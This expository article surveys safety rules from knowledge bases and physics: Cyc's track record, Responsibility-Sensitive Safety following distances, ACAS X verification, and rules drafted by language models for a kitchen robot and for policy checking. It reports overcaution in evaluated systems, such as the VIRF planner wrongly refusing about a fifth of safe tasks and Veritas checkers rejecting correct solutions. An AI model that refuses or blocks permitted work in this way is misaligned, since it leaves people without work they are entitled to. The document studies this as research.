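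Cyc has a tool that warns encoders when a new statement seems to contradict an existing one. It finds only the contradictions that Cyc's reasoners derive, and consistency is undecidable in general, as it is for Reiter's machine descriptions. Lenat's team never aimed for consistency across the whole knowledge base, so contexts may contradict each other.

A trail can't show what is missing from it, either. If nobody had entered the fact about Vitoria, Cyc would conclude that Fred speaks Spanish at home and give a short, reasonable explanation. Although Cyc's statements are very general, most don't follow from any deeper theory. People checked them by hand, one at a time, as they checked MYCIN's rules. Cyc has no overall specification to verify them against because, as Davis notes, it isn't meant to perform any particular task.

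### The evidence on performance

Outsiders have had few chances to test Cyc. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a list of questions. According to *CYC: Building HAL*, Pratt found the system impressive but unstable and able to work only within narrow limits, and he never got to ask his prepared questions. A mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, summarises the gaps the visit revealed. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that it isn't a drink. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. Both accounts are second-hand, and Cyc was then a small fraction of its later size.

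The same message suggests that Cyc did better on a Pentagon test, which apparently involved entering about 300 pages of data and then asking questions about them. In the late 1990s Cycorp was also part of a larger team that worked on challenge problems for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, such as planning how troops could get past a damaged bridge. Because Cycorp was only one member of the team, the results are weak evidence of what Cyc could do by itself. Cycorp's program came last in Project Halo's chemistry test.

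The medical work is more encouraging. *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that finds patients for clinical studies. A doctor can type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system should return suitable patients with the reasoning behind each choice. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new statements, but that 95 per cent of the statements it used to answer queries were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc's general knowledge carried over to a specialist field, though the figure comes from Cyc's founder.

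In another project with the clinic, Cyc searched for causal explanations of statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Lenat and Marcus describe a chain of about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the clinic's database. Checking this prediction is a much better test than reading the chain, because a false explanation could fail it. But Lenat and Marcus don't report how many such predictions were correct.

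Cycorp also built a terrorism database for the US government, covering more than 2,000 individuals and 6,500 attacks. Liu found press reports from 2003 that Cyc had generated a scenario, six months before the real attacks, in which terrorists sent anthrax through the post. Another of its scenarios was an attack on the Hoover Dam by 1,000 dolphins carrying explosives. Without a count of all the scenarios Cyc generated, nobody can tell whether the anthrax one was more than luck.

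In 2016 Davis reasoned that Cyc's customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had paid for it for 30 years. But the customers hadn't published how they used it, and even researchers who worked on knowledge bases mostly considered Cyc a failure and used Wikipedia and other free resources instead. The few published examples of Cyc's reasoning mostly involved simple classification. Davis and Marcus had complained in 2015 that no systematic evaluation of Cyc existed, and Marcus's later article with Lenat didn't provide one.

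Liu reviewed four decades of papers, talks and deleted web pages, and concluded that Cyc had failed. In the commercial uses Liu could trace, Cyc did much the same work as ordinary expert systems and database tools. Former employees wrote anonymously online that programmers had hand-coded some of the answers Lenat believed came from general reasoning. Liu treats these accounts as unverified, and secrecy makes it hard to prove either success or failure. The evidence that Cyc missed Lenat's original goal is stronger. He had expected Cyc to be learning by reading within a decade or two, but in 2023 people were still checking each statement by hand before entering it.

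Lenat died that year. By then language models had learned from text much of what Lenat thought people would have to write down first, and in 2026 they routinely handle sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Lenat and Marcus had hoped to combine the two approaches, with language models drafting statements for Cyc to correct. Cyc remains a private commercial product. Cycorp withdrew the public version in 2017 and the research version around 2019, so outsiders can no longer inspect even the parts it had released. Liu wrote to the company asking whether it had tried Cyc on any public benchmark, and got no reply.

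## Collision avoidance: safety rules derived from the equations of motion

Most of Cyc's rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. The equations for a braking car or a climbing aircraft are short, and people have tested them for centuries, so they should be a good theory from which to derive a system's rules. Researchers have used them to calculate how far a self-driving car must stay behind the car in front, and to check a collision-avoidance system's advice to pilots.

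### A safe following distance

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that test driving alone could never show that a self-driving car is safe enough. By its figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours. To show that a machine is a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive some 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the software.

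RSS requires that the car never *causes* an accident, rather than that it never has one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. RSS defines causing an accident by turning five common-sense rules into mathematics. The rules cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility, and avoiding other people's accidents where possible.

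The rule about hitting someone from behind needs a safe distance, d, which depends on six quantities:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest the front car will brake.

Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can, at the worst possible moment.

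1. For ρ seconds the rear car hasn't reacted and may even be speeding up. It travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v stops after v²/(2b). The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min).
3. The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max).
4. The gap has to cover the difference.

This gives

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

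or zero if the result is negative. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², then

d = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 62.6 m

Many drivers instead use the surface rule of staying two seconds behind, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the formula gives 40.6 metres, so the two rules almost agree. At 4 m/s², the two-second rule leaves the driver more than 20 metres short, and the driver cannot tell this from the rule.

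### Proving it for a whole journey

The formula covers a single emergency, so RSS adds a "proper response" to cover a whole journey. When the gap falls below d, the rear car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe.

The proof resembles Rushby's for the grocery bags. The gap must become unsafe before the rear car can hit the front car. From that moment, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. The proof also holds in traffic with several cars, because a car can calculate its response to each of the others separately and obey the strictest limit.

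In the fault-diagnosis models of Deep Space One, a valve had only a few possible states, so a model checker could search them all. Speeds and positions vary continuously, so here a proof has to reason about the equations themselves. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, did this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Their proof uses a condition that stays true throughout the drive:

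x_r + v_r²/(2b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2b_max)

Here x_r and x_f are the cars' positions, so the condition means the rear car can always stop before the point where the front car would. They also proved the rule for two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, but left sideways movement for later work. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends this kind of proof to junctions.

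Writing a machine-checked proof also requires stating assumptions that are easy to miss. The published formula compares only the two cars' final positions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that this comparison can fail if the rear car has better brakes, because the cars may collide while both are still moving.

Suppose a sports car that brakes at 8 m/s² is following a loaded lorry that brakes at 4 m/s², with the other numbers as before. The formula gives a safe distance of 4.6 metres. During the response time the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres, to about 1.1. The sports car is then doing 23 m/s and the lorry 16, and the sports car would gain another 6.1 metres before their speeds matched. It therefore hits the lorry, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula gives a safe distance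 of 9.6 metres.

The original proof assumes in passing that b_min is smaller than b_max, but the statement of the result doesn't mention this. Strauss and Mitsch list it among their starting conditions. So even when the theory is only a few lines of school physics, a rule can fail to follow from it in cases that the rule's authors weren't thinking about.

### The numbers in the formula

The proof is the same whatever values engineers choose, but the distance changes a great deal.

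| Assumption changed | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None (ρ = 1, a = 3, b_min = 4, b_max = 8) | 62.6 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 40.6 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 2 m/s² | 128.8 m |
| The response takes 1.5 seconds | 83.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 87.6 m |

The rear car can't measure how hard the car in front can brake, so the proof assumes a limit, b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that if the front car brakes harder than this, the proof fails and the cars may crash. A very high b_max would make this rare, but cars would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would disrupt normal traffic. They want regulators to choose the numbers, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

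If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² when the agreed limit is 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it without having "caused" the accident under RSS. The claim that an RSS car never causes an accident therefore rests partly on a definition of blame, although the theorem about distances is a result in physics. Other definitions are possible. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns responsibility for simulated crashes with three models and uses RSS only as a cross-check. Its main model comes from a United Nations regulation.

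Road conditions vary even more than brakes. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response time. When the rear car could brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration due to gravity) and the front car at up to 1 g, 40.5 metres was enough. When the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface, the rear car needed 695 metres. A car that always kept the distance needed for ice would be too cautious to be useful in summer.

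They suggested dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as a flat, dry motorway at about 55 mph, and using the worst case within each set. The car would switch between sets as conditions changed. Near freezing, for example, it would allow for ice on a bridge before anyone had seen any, which the ice lamp could not do. Engineers could prove the distance safe within each set, but the car might still choose the wrong set. That remaining uncertainty is easier to see than it would be in a single value of b_min. The criticism came partly from within Intel, which was testing RSS cars with Mobileye, paid for this work and employed Weast.

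*ScenePilot* (2026) still describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which is desirable for a safety guarantee but unhelpful for finding test scenarios at the edge of what a car can survive. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), adapts RSS to driver assistance and allows other braking patterns. It keeps the formal guarantee, provided everyone on the road complies.

### Advice from an optimised table

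RSS derives its driving rules from the equations of motion, but the airborne system ACAS X was developed differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it as the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems issue advisories to change or keep vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

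Engineers based TCAS on the geometry of flight paths. For ACAS X, they built a model of how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. They gave near-collisions a large penalty and each advisory a small one, since unnecessary advisories disturb pilots. A computer then calculated a table of scores for every possible advisory in many situations. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the best score.

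The table may well give good advice on average, but nobody can read it and see why a particular entry is safe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore first used the equations of vertical motion to work out when each advisory is safe, and only then compared the table with their answers. The FAA sponsored their work, which they did alongside the system's developers.

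### Safe regions from vertical motion

Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot to climb at a speed of at least u, and the aircraft's present vertical speed is v, both measured relative to the other aircraft. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards by at least c until the aircraft reaches u. If the pilot does no more than this, the height gained after t seconds is

h(t) = vt + ½ct² until the aircraft reaches u

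h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2c) after that

A pilot who climbs harder than the advisory requires will be higher at every moment than one who climbs as slowly as it permits. If an intruder starts below the path of the slowest permitted climb, checking that one path therefore covers the infinitely many flights the advisory allows. The advisory is safe if the path is more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

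For example, two aircraft might be flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, with a closing speed of 800 feet per second. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. In the model, the acceleration c is g/4, or about 8 feet per second squared.

1. The aircraft reaches the required speed after 3.1 seconds, and from then on h(t) ≈ 25t − 39.
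2. It has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds.
3. In that time the gap closes by about 4,450 feet, and the aircraft must still be 500 feet apart.
4. The advisory is therefore safe if they start more than about 4,950 feet apart.

A pilot who flies level for five seconds before reacting needs another 4,000 feet. The full model is more conservative because it accounts for the possibility that the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

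Jeannin and colleagues then described the encounter as a loop. ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that is safe by these conditions, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft move according to the equations. They used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that no near-collision can occur however often the loop repeats.

They wrote the conditions in two ways. One version refers to every future moment, which made the proof easier. The other is a list of cases that a computer can check by simple arithmetic on the aircraft's present positions and speeds. They proved the two versions equivalent, so the second has the same guarantee. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair of formulas to show how engineers can carry a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

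### Comparing the table with the theory

The researchers compared version 13 of the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the conditions but another advisory would have met them. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, there were about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent. The other 97.7 per cent were not all safe, because they include points where no available advisory meets the conditions.

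*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that is easy to check by hand. An aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher is descending at 25 feet per second. The horizontal gap between them is shrinking at 200 feet per second, so it will close in 20 seconds.

- If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft climbs 660 feet while the intruder drops 500. They pass 560 feet apart.
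- The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains only about 68 feet, and the intruder passes about 32 feet above it.

Here the advice creates the danger it is meant to prevent, unless ACAS X corrects it in time. In a similar case, Jeannin and colleagues (2015) traced the problem mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. The developers had independently found the behaviour in the 20-second example through simulations and were already addressing it in the next revision. This agreement supports the method, but it also means that the proofs weren't the only way to find that fault.

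ACAS X can change its advice every second, and it often waits before issuing a disruptive advisory. When the developers ran some of the other counterexamples through the complete system, it resolved many of them with later advice. The researchers therefore derived a second set of conditions, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent a near-collision. By this standard, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard they assumed the pilot would react.

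The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and descending faster. The table's advice is to keep descending, and because the strongest available descent is only slightly faster, no later advisory to descend or climb can prevent the near-collision. An initial advisory to climb would have prevented it. The researchers turned cases like this into short test encounters for the developers.

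Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification of the table. ACAS X interpolates between grid points, so in the middle of a cell it can choose an advisory that isn't the best at any corner. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near. The theorem about the safe regions is still proven, but it covers ACAS X only where the system's advice stays inside those regions.

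### Derived rules as a check on another system

ACAS X has the same division of labour as Rushby's cargo-loading example. Optimisation produces the advice, and the equations of motion test it.

Jeannin and colleagues wrote their equations separately from the probabilistic model behind the table, which gave them a chance of finding errors in it. Livingstone and its simulator, by contrast, normally shared one model. The equations aren't fully independent of the model behind the table, however, because the figures for how quickly pilots respond come from the designers of ACAS X.

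The researchers discussed three ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X itself:

- The optimisation could give a prohibitive penalty to advice outside the regions. This is the most direct method, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.
- A separate checker could replace unsafe advice just before it reaches the pilot. This gives the strongest guarantee but adds a new component to the system.
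- The regions could become one more of the adjustments that ACAS X already makes in flight. This fits the existing design best, though its interaction with the other adjustments would need study.

Engineers can use the RSS rules in the same way. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a car with two controllers and a switch. The main controller can be a black box, such as a neural network. When the gap becomes unsafe, the switch hands control to a simple backup that carries out the proper response, then returns control once the gap is comfortably safe. Nobody has to prove anything about the neural network, but the backup, the switch and the sensors must work. A mistake in ordinary code of this kind left the engine running on Deep Space One. According to Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale*, the company's system has an independent "Guardian"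 layer that checks every driving decision.

A checker can also test whether the theory still fits the car. Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X to derive monitors that compare a car's measured motion with what the model allows. If worn brakes slow the car by 3 m/s² when the model requires at least 4, the monitor reports a mismatch. This improves on a proof that nobody revisits after the car leaves the factory. But the warning may come only when the car brakes hard, which is too late to increase the gap.

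### Sensors and other people

All these calculations start from measured positions and speeds. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if a car's sensors miss the vehicle ahead, RSS can't guarantee that the car won't hit it. Jeannin and colleagues likewise assumed that ACAS X has perfect information about both aircraft.

Mobileye replies that companies should treat errors of perception separately from errors of judgement. Whether there is a car ahead is a matter of fact, so engineers can measure how often the sensors get it wrong. Regulators should decide what counts as a reasonable risk, and RSS then aims to eliminate accidents caused by the car's own decisions. To make errors of perception rare, Mobileye uses one subsystem with cameras and another with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It multiplies their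 failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Suppose each has a critical failure in one hour out of 32,000. If the failures are independent, both subsystems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If instead all the failures happen in the 1 per cent of hours with the worst weather, each subsystem fails in about one of every 320 such hours, and both fail together about once in 10 million hours overall, 100 times as often. The astronaut's backpack program relied on a similar assumption. Using different kinds of sensor should make joint failures rarer, but measuring by how much requires data from bad conditions.

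Other road users can also break the assumptions. Koopman and colleagues mention a front car that hits a fallen boulder and so stops faster than any brakes could manage, another that slides backwards down an icy hill, and a lorry that spills slime eels across the road. RSS requires a car to take evasive action when someone else misbehaves, if it can do so without causing another accident. This rule is sensible, but such an action may not be available.

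The first proofs for aircraft assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that, under certain conditions, one pilot can always prevent a collision by manoeuvring, even if the other makes the worst possible moves. The intruder's ability to manoeuvre still needs a limit, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft.

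The equations also do not predict whom the pilot will obey. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The ACAS X proofs assume that the pilot follows the advisory within a few seconds, so they do not apply if the pilot follows the controller instead, even if the physics is accurate.

### Standards and use on the road

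The industry has tried to agree on these assumptions because so much depends on them. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what an automated car's safety model must assume about other road users. According to the committee's slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), RSS was one of several contributions. Weast chaired the committee, and its other officers came from Uber and the self-driving company Waymo.

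The standard lists the minimum assumptions and foreseeable situations to consider. A separate document, IEEE (2024), recommends ways to choose and check values for the assumptions, and IEEE also lists a 2025 amendment to the standard. This partly provides what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted from regulators, though a recommended practice doesn't have the force of law.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the formula to driving software that runs outside the vehicle. If a slow connection added half a second to the response time in the example above, the safe distance would grow from 62.6 to 83.4 metres, an increase that a surface rule learned from ordinary cars couldn't predict.

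There is much less evidence from the road. Mobileye (2026) reported in September that its self-driving system accounted for more than 60 per cent of valid German permits for testing Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human help under set conditions. In an earlier post, Mobileye (2026) reported that in March the certification body TÜV SÜD had recommended the company's safety management system for such vehicles. The permits show that the system is widely used in testing, and the audit concerns how the company manages safety, but neither measures how often the cars crash or how often another driver brakes harder than the formula assumes.

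## Knowledge bases that language models draft from documents

The rules for braking cars and climbing aircraft come from a few equations. Most other safety knowledge is in manuals, official leaflets and company policies, and encoding such texts by hand is expensive, as Project Halo showed. Language models can now write the first draft, which saves a great deal of labour, but a draft can be free of logical errors and still misstate its source.

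### Kitchen rules from forty documents

In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a knowledge base for a simulated household robot. In their Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework (VIRF), a language model plans the robot's actions and a logic program checks each plan against a store of known hazards.

The hazards came from about 40 documents on kitchen safety, by fire departments, food agencies, insurers and others. Experts worked through them one topic at a time:

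1. The expert enters a question, such as what the rules are for electrical appliances near water.
2. A search program finds relevant passages. One manual, for example, warns that contact with tap water can lead to electric shock.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5, drafts a rule in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard logical language for defining categories. It has to cite the exact sentences it used.
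4. Software replaces the draft's terms with equivalent ones from the knowledge base, suggests where new terms belong, and checks that the rule doesn't contradict the existing ones.
5. The expert compares the rule with the cited sentences and accepts, corrects or rejects it.

| Experts' decision | Drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 63 | 50.8% |
| Accepted after minor corrections | 21 | 16.9% |
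| Accepted after major corrections | 8 | 6.5% |
| Rejected | 32 | 25.8% |

Three experts produced the 92 accepted rules in two working days, and spent about 3.5 minutes checking each one. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about half an hour of work per accepted rule, compared with about 30 hours per law in SRI's chemistry pilot. The comparison favors the language model, because the chemical laws were more complex and had to support calculations while most kitchen rules are single warnings, but the saving is still large.

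Expert review was still essential, since the experts had to change or reject almost half of the drafts. Some of these were too broad, such as a rule that covered all liquids when only flammable ones were dangerous. In others, the model had inferred hazards that the source didn't support. Wu and colleagues don't report a second, independent check of the 92 rules, so it is unclear how many mistakes the experts missed.

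### Soup in a metal pot

VIRF separates general concepts from facts about kitchens. A core layer defines agents, actions and objects, a domain layer adds things like appliances and food, and a scenario layer selects the rules each task needs. Where possible, the rules refer to materials and states instead of named objects, so a rule about metal in a microwave also covers a metal object that nobody listed, provided the robot recognises the material.

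Suppose the task is to heat some soup. The planner proposes to put the pot in the microwave, close the door and turn the microwave on. The knowledge base contains two relevant statements:

- A microwave is unsafe if it is on and contains something metal.
- Every pot is metal.

The checker simulates the plan one action at a time, and a reasoning program works out the consequences of each action. The checker finds nothing wrong until the last step, when the microwave is on with the pot inside. The planner then receives a report identifying the step, the rule and the facts responsible. In the published example, the planner pours the soup into a glass bowl and tries again.

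The verdict follows from the two statements, but the second is false because some pots are glass or clay. This error only makes the robot too cautious. The opposite error, such as a statement that no bowl is metal, could make it miss a danger.

Wu and colleagues chose OWL partly because it treats an unstated fact as unknown, whereas Prolog treats it as false. But the reasoning program reports only the dangers it can prove, so this choice alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Somebody had to write an extra rule that a running microwave is dangerous if it contains an object of unknown material. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that without a suitable rule, the system wouldn't identify putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe.

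### What the drafted rules contributed

The main test used 210 tasks in simulated kitchens, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner.

| Set-up | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner with a second model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Planner with all the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
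| VIRF with drafted rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| VIRF with hand-written rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |
| VIRF without explanations | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The explanations helped, because without them the planner gave up on a third of the safe tasks. But the drafted rules alone were barely better than no rules. Nearly all the improvement in safety came from a small set of rules that Wu and colleagues wrote by hand. They explain that safety documents leave out common sense, which Lenat built Cyc to supply.

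The choice of test probably mattered too. About 45 per cent of the test's hazards came from simple actions, mainly throwing, breaking, dirtying and dropping things, and four of the hand-written rules forbid these actions. Another rule concerns a tomato in a running coffee machine, although Wu and colleagues describe the hand-written rules as general. A further rule treats any mug in a microwave as dangerous, which may be one reason VIRF refused so many safe tasks.

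The drafted rules had little chance to prove useful. More than a quarter of them concern food safety and chemicals, and the simulator doesn't have raw meat. Wu and colleagues tried some of these rules on computer-generated pictures instead. When the planner saw bottles of ammonia and bleach beside a dirty sink, it planned to pour from both, while VIRF refused the task. This shows that the rules can matter, but not how often, because only a few chosen scenes were tested.

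The zero in the last row also depends on accurate descriptions of the kitchens, which a person had corrected by hand. VIRF's vision system scored only 76.3 per cent at identifying objects. Even with corrected descriptions, 1.3 per cent of VIRF's plans were hazardous when it used a weaker planner. The zero is therefore a good test result, but the logic does not guarantee it. Wu and colleagues warn that the word "verifiable" may give users a false sense of security.

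### A company policy as logic

Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer starts by uploading a document of up to 50,000 characters. AWS says the software then identifies the main concepts, splits the text into small units, translates each unit into logic and combines the results.

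The finished policy consists of variables, such as whether an employee works full time, and rules that connect them, such as "if full-time, then eligible for benefits". A report scores how well the rules cover and match the document, and links each rule to the sentences it is based on. The customer can then correct and test the rules.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the conversation into the policy's variables. A solver works out whether the answer contradicts the rules, follows from them or depends on something the answer leaves out. The service only reports its findings, and the customer's program decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask for more information. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind the service.

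Language models therefore translate at two stages. They translate the policy once, and people can review the result, but they also translate every conversation while the chatbot is running, usually without human review. If confidence in a translation falls below a set threshold, the service marks it as ambiguous and gives no verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

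AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). This is the company's own best-case figure, and it doesn't measure the share of wrong answers that the service approves. A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

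Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, propose a similar division of labour for common sense. A language model translates between English and logic, and a program called s(CASP) does the reasoning. Like MYCIN, s(CASP) starts from a question and works backwards through its rules, and the resulting proof doubles as an explanation. It can also handle exceptions:

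- X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is abnormal.
- X is abnormal if X is a penguin.

Given that Tweety is a bird, s(CASP) infers that Tweety flies, but it no longer does so if somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin. Tudor and colleagues argue that a few such mechanisms can meet all of Lenat and Marcus's requirements for trustworthy AI, without Cyc's many specialised reasoners. But s(CASP) replaces only the reasoners, so people or language models still have to supply the millions of statements that Cyc's staff wrote.

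### Choosing rules from a library

A language model can also select rules that people have already written. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes programs that check other agents' work. In a customer-service task, for example, the program reads the conversation and the company's database from before and after it to decide whether the agent did its job. Task descriptions often leave out the rules of the business, so the coding agent can search for them in a library of 19,603 entries. A simple script assembled the library from existing test materials, mostly experts' marking criteria for finance and law.

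Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with the official ones using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of verdicts that agree, and e is the share that would agree by chance. If 90 per cent agree and chance would give 50 per cent, κ is 0.8. On 58 airline and banking tasks, Veritas scored 0.787 with the library and 0.472 without it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated runs of two other set-ups, the scores changed by at most 0.083, so the library probably made a real difference. The library made no difference on software repairs, because Veritas uses it only when a checker has access to what the agent did or said, and for repairs the checker has access only to the repaired code.

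Airlines and banking account for 775 of the entries, so the result gives little information about the other 18,828. The airline entries came from other tasks in the same benchmark, and the banking entries were the titles of its policy documents, so a library from an unrelated source might help less.

In one task, a silver member of an airline's loyalty scheme books a basic-economy ticket and asks for the full free baggage allowance. The correct number of bags is one. Without Veritas's additions, a coding agent looked at past basic-economy bookings, saw no bags and wrote a checker that rejected the correct booking. With the additions, the agent found an entry giving silver members two free bags in ordinary economy. It guessed that basic economy allows one fewer, which gave the right answer but didn't follow from the library.

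Veritas's checkers were also too strict. On a set of difficult computing tasks, all the reference solutions were correct, but the checkers accepted only 45 per cent of them.

### A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning

Suppose an airline lets passengers correct a name on a ticket if, and only if, they send an email within 24 hours of buying it. Let E mean that the passenger sent the email in time, and A that the airline allows the correction. The right formula is

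A ⇔ E

but a language model might write

E ⇒ A

This draft is well formed and true, but it covers only half of the policy. If the chatbot tells a passenger who phoned a week later that the airline will correct the name, its answer amounts to A ∧ ¬E. That contradicts the right formula but not the draft, so the solver, though working correctly, finds no contradiction.

For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), human experts examined 100 model-written formulas, and one of the most common types of error they found included translating "if and only if" in only one direction. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns of a more drastic error, in which a policy contains the bare statement "eligible for parental leave" as a rule and the solver therefore treats everybody as eligible.

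The best measurements come from mathematics, where researchers use language models to translate problems into Lean, a formal language with a program that rejects ill-formed statements. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) reports that the share of translations Lean accepts rose from about 53 to 76 per cent in two years. In their own experiments, models that could use Lean's error messages produced more correct translations, mainly by repairing ill-formed ones. The number of well-formed but wrong translations hardly changed, because new errors replaced the ones the models fixed.

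People make these mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4 per cent of the human-written statements in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems, and in 38.5 per cent of those in ProofNet, another collection. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) puts the share of faulty statements in miniF2F at about 40 per cent. The two miniF2F figures may differ because the papers used different versions of the collection or different standards, but both are high for statements that other researchers had treated as correct.

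### Catching mistranslations

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes one way to check a translation from English into logic. The method translates a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method looks for the faulty step and tries to repair it. Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on two Texas legal codes.

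However, the method can miss the airline mistake. A faithful translation of E ⇒ A is "passengers who email in time can correct the name", and formalizing that sentence gives E ⇒ A again, so the two formulas agree even though both are wrong. Someone who compared the new English sentence with the original policy might notice the difference, but *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can also hide an error. If the model writes "only passengers who email in time can correct the name", the English looks right while the formula is wrong.

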